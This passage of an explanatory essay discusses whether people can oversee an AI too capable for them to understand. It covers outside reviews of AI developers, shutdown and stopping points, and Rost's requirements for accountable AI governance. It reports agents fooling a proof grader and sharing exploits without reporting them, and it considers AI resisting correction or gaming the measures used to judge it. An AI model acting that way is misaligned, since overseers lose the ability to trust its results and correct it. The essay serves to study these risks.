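Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which 100 AI agents wrote mathematical proofs. After they had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the group used it to get fake proofs of the other 34 problems accepted in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

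People also can't assume that AI systems will object. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. So far there is no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop this. One explanation is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the honest ones may never have seen it.

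If an AI reviewer objected to plan B, people would have two conflicting reports and no way to tell which was right. They could still make a rule that any disagreement delays the plan. People could apply this rule without understanding the plan, but it would let a faulty or biased reviewer block every change.

### How outsiders review AI developers now

Outside reviewers of AI companies already struggle with questions that people can understand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the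 review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reasoning would not reassure anyone about plan B, because an AI that could compare the plans when no human could would be far more capable than the models METR reviewed.

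METR had much better access for a study it published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but they had to trust its reading of the evidence. In a related report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

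Lack of access was a large part of the difficulty, and better rules could improve access. For example, when a judge hears evidence in private, the company concerned doesn't decide what goes into the judgment. Rost distinguishes this lack of access, which he calls opacity, from incomprehensibility, where people would not understand even if they could see everything. In a 2016 Wisconsin case, a court allowed judges to use a program that estimated whether offenders would commit more crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood that method if they had seen it, but full disclosure would not make plan B understandable.

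Access would not solve everything even now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a company's tests only because training taught it to. METR's reviewers therefore had to rely on judgment because they could not run a check as Lean's users could.

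Anthropic also included a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it doesn't make the assessment more independent, because Anthropic's own AI is commenting on whether Anthropic's AI is safe.

### The power to stop

Being able to stop the AI would be useful even if nobody could review its reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the company's own models, places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and if it cannot finish a task within the rules, it must fail instead of finding a way around them. The 37-page draft appeared in September and will guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The code describes how Microsoft wants its models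 to behave, but is not yet evidence that they will.

Anyone could order a shutdown without understanding plan B, but choosing the right moment is harder. A surgeon who stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if she had finished or never begun. Plan B might also have stages when stopping would do harm, and only the AI would know which ones they were. People could reduce this risk by requiring the AI to name safe stopping points before it starts, and by stopping the plan at the early ones as a test. A safe stop at an early point would not prove that the later points were safe.

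The AI must also be willing to stop, or unable to resist. Rost sees three ways to achieve this, each with a problem. Developers could give the AI the goal of accepting correction, but giving an AI the right goals is the original difficulty. They could build barriers that no AI can get around, but nobody has shown how to do that for an AI this capable. Or they could make the AI too weak to resist, but then it probably couldn't compare the plans either. Rost adds that a capable AI might accept correction because it concludes that it can do its job only if people trust it. That is possible, but people would then depend on the AI's own reasoning for their protection.

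### Why separate checks can fail together

Institutions usually have several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Rost's example is a central bank, whose reasoning may be hard to follow. Legislators can question its governor, and even if that check is weak, they can still compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint someone else.

Rost argues that this separation breaks down when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. If they cannot follow its reasoning, they also cannot tell whether its answers to their questions are good. They may see the outcome without knowing how much of it the AI caused, so they have no sound basis for deciding whether to replace the AI. All three checks require overseers who can evaluate the AI's performance for themselves.

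Rost sets six requirements for giving an AI a role in government, and three of them fail together when no person can follow its decisions. Legitimacy requires that people can assess the reasons for a decision, accountability requires that they can assess how well the AI has done, and freedom from domination requires that they can contest what it does. The other three could fail for separate reasons, because an AI might resist correction, gradually take over more decisions, or leave society with no backup if it fails.

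One objection is that an AI nobody understands is bound to fail Rost's test, because the requirements come from democratic theories in which people are already expected to understand their government. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the accountability requirement. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that an AI beyond human understanding could pass it. The objection is weaker when the AI is meant to act as a surrogate, because doctors, advocates and judges have to understand the decisions they review for practical reasons that don't depend on any theory of democracy.

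The argument is strongest for checks on the merits of a decision. A fixed expiry date or a ban on owning a stake in plan B would not fail just because people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. But these rules could fail along with the other checks if the AI had to interpret their exceptions or became powerful enough to ignore them.

Rost also considers whether people could judge an AI by its results, as patients judge a surgeon without following the operation. This works if people can tell what would have happened otherwise. A very capable AI might change so much that they have nothing to compare the results with, and it could learn to influence the measures used to judge it.

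Several AI systems with different goals might check one another better than people could check a single AI. Rost analyses only a single AI that at least tries to do its job, and leaves groups of AIs for later work. Rost also suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcome. The AI could then be responsible for plan B's cures, because people can tell whether they have recovered from a disease, but it would have no authority to impose the unfamiliar goods.
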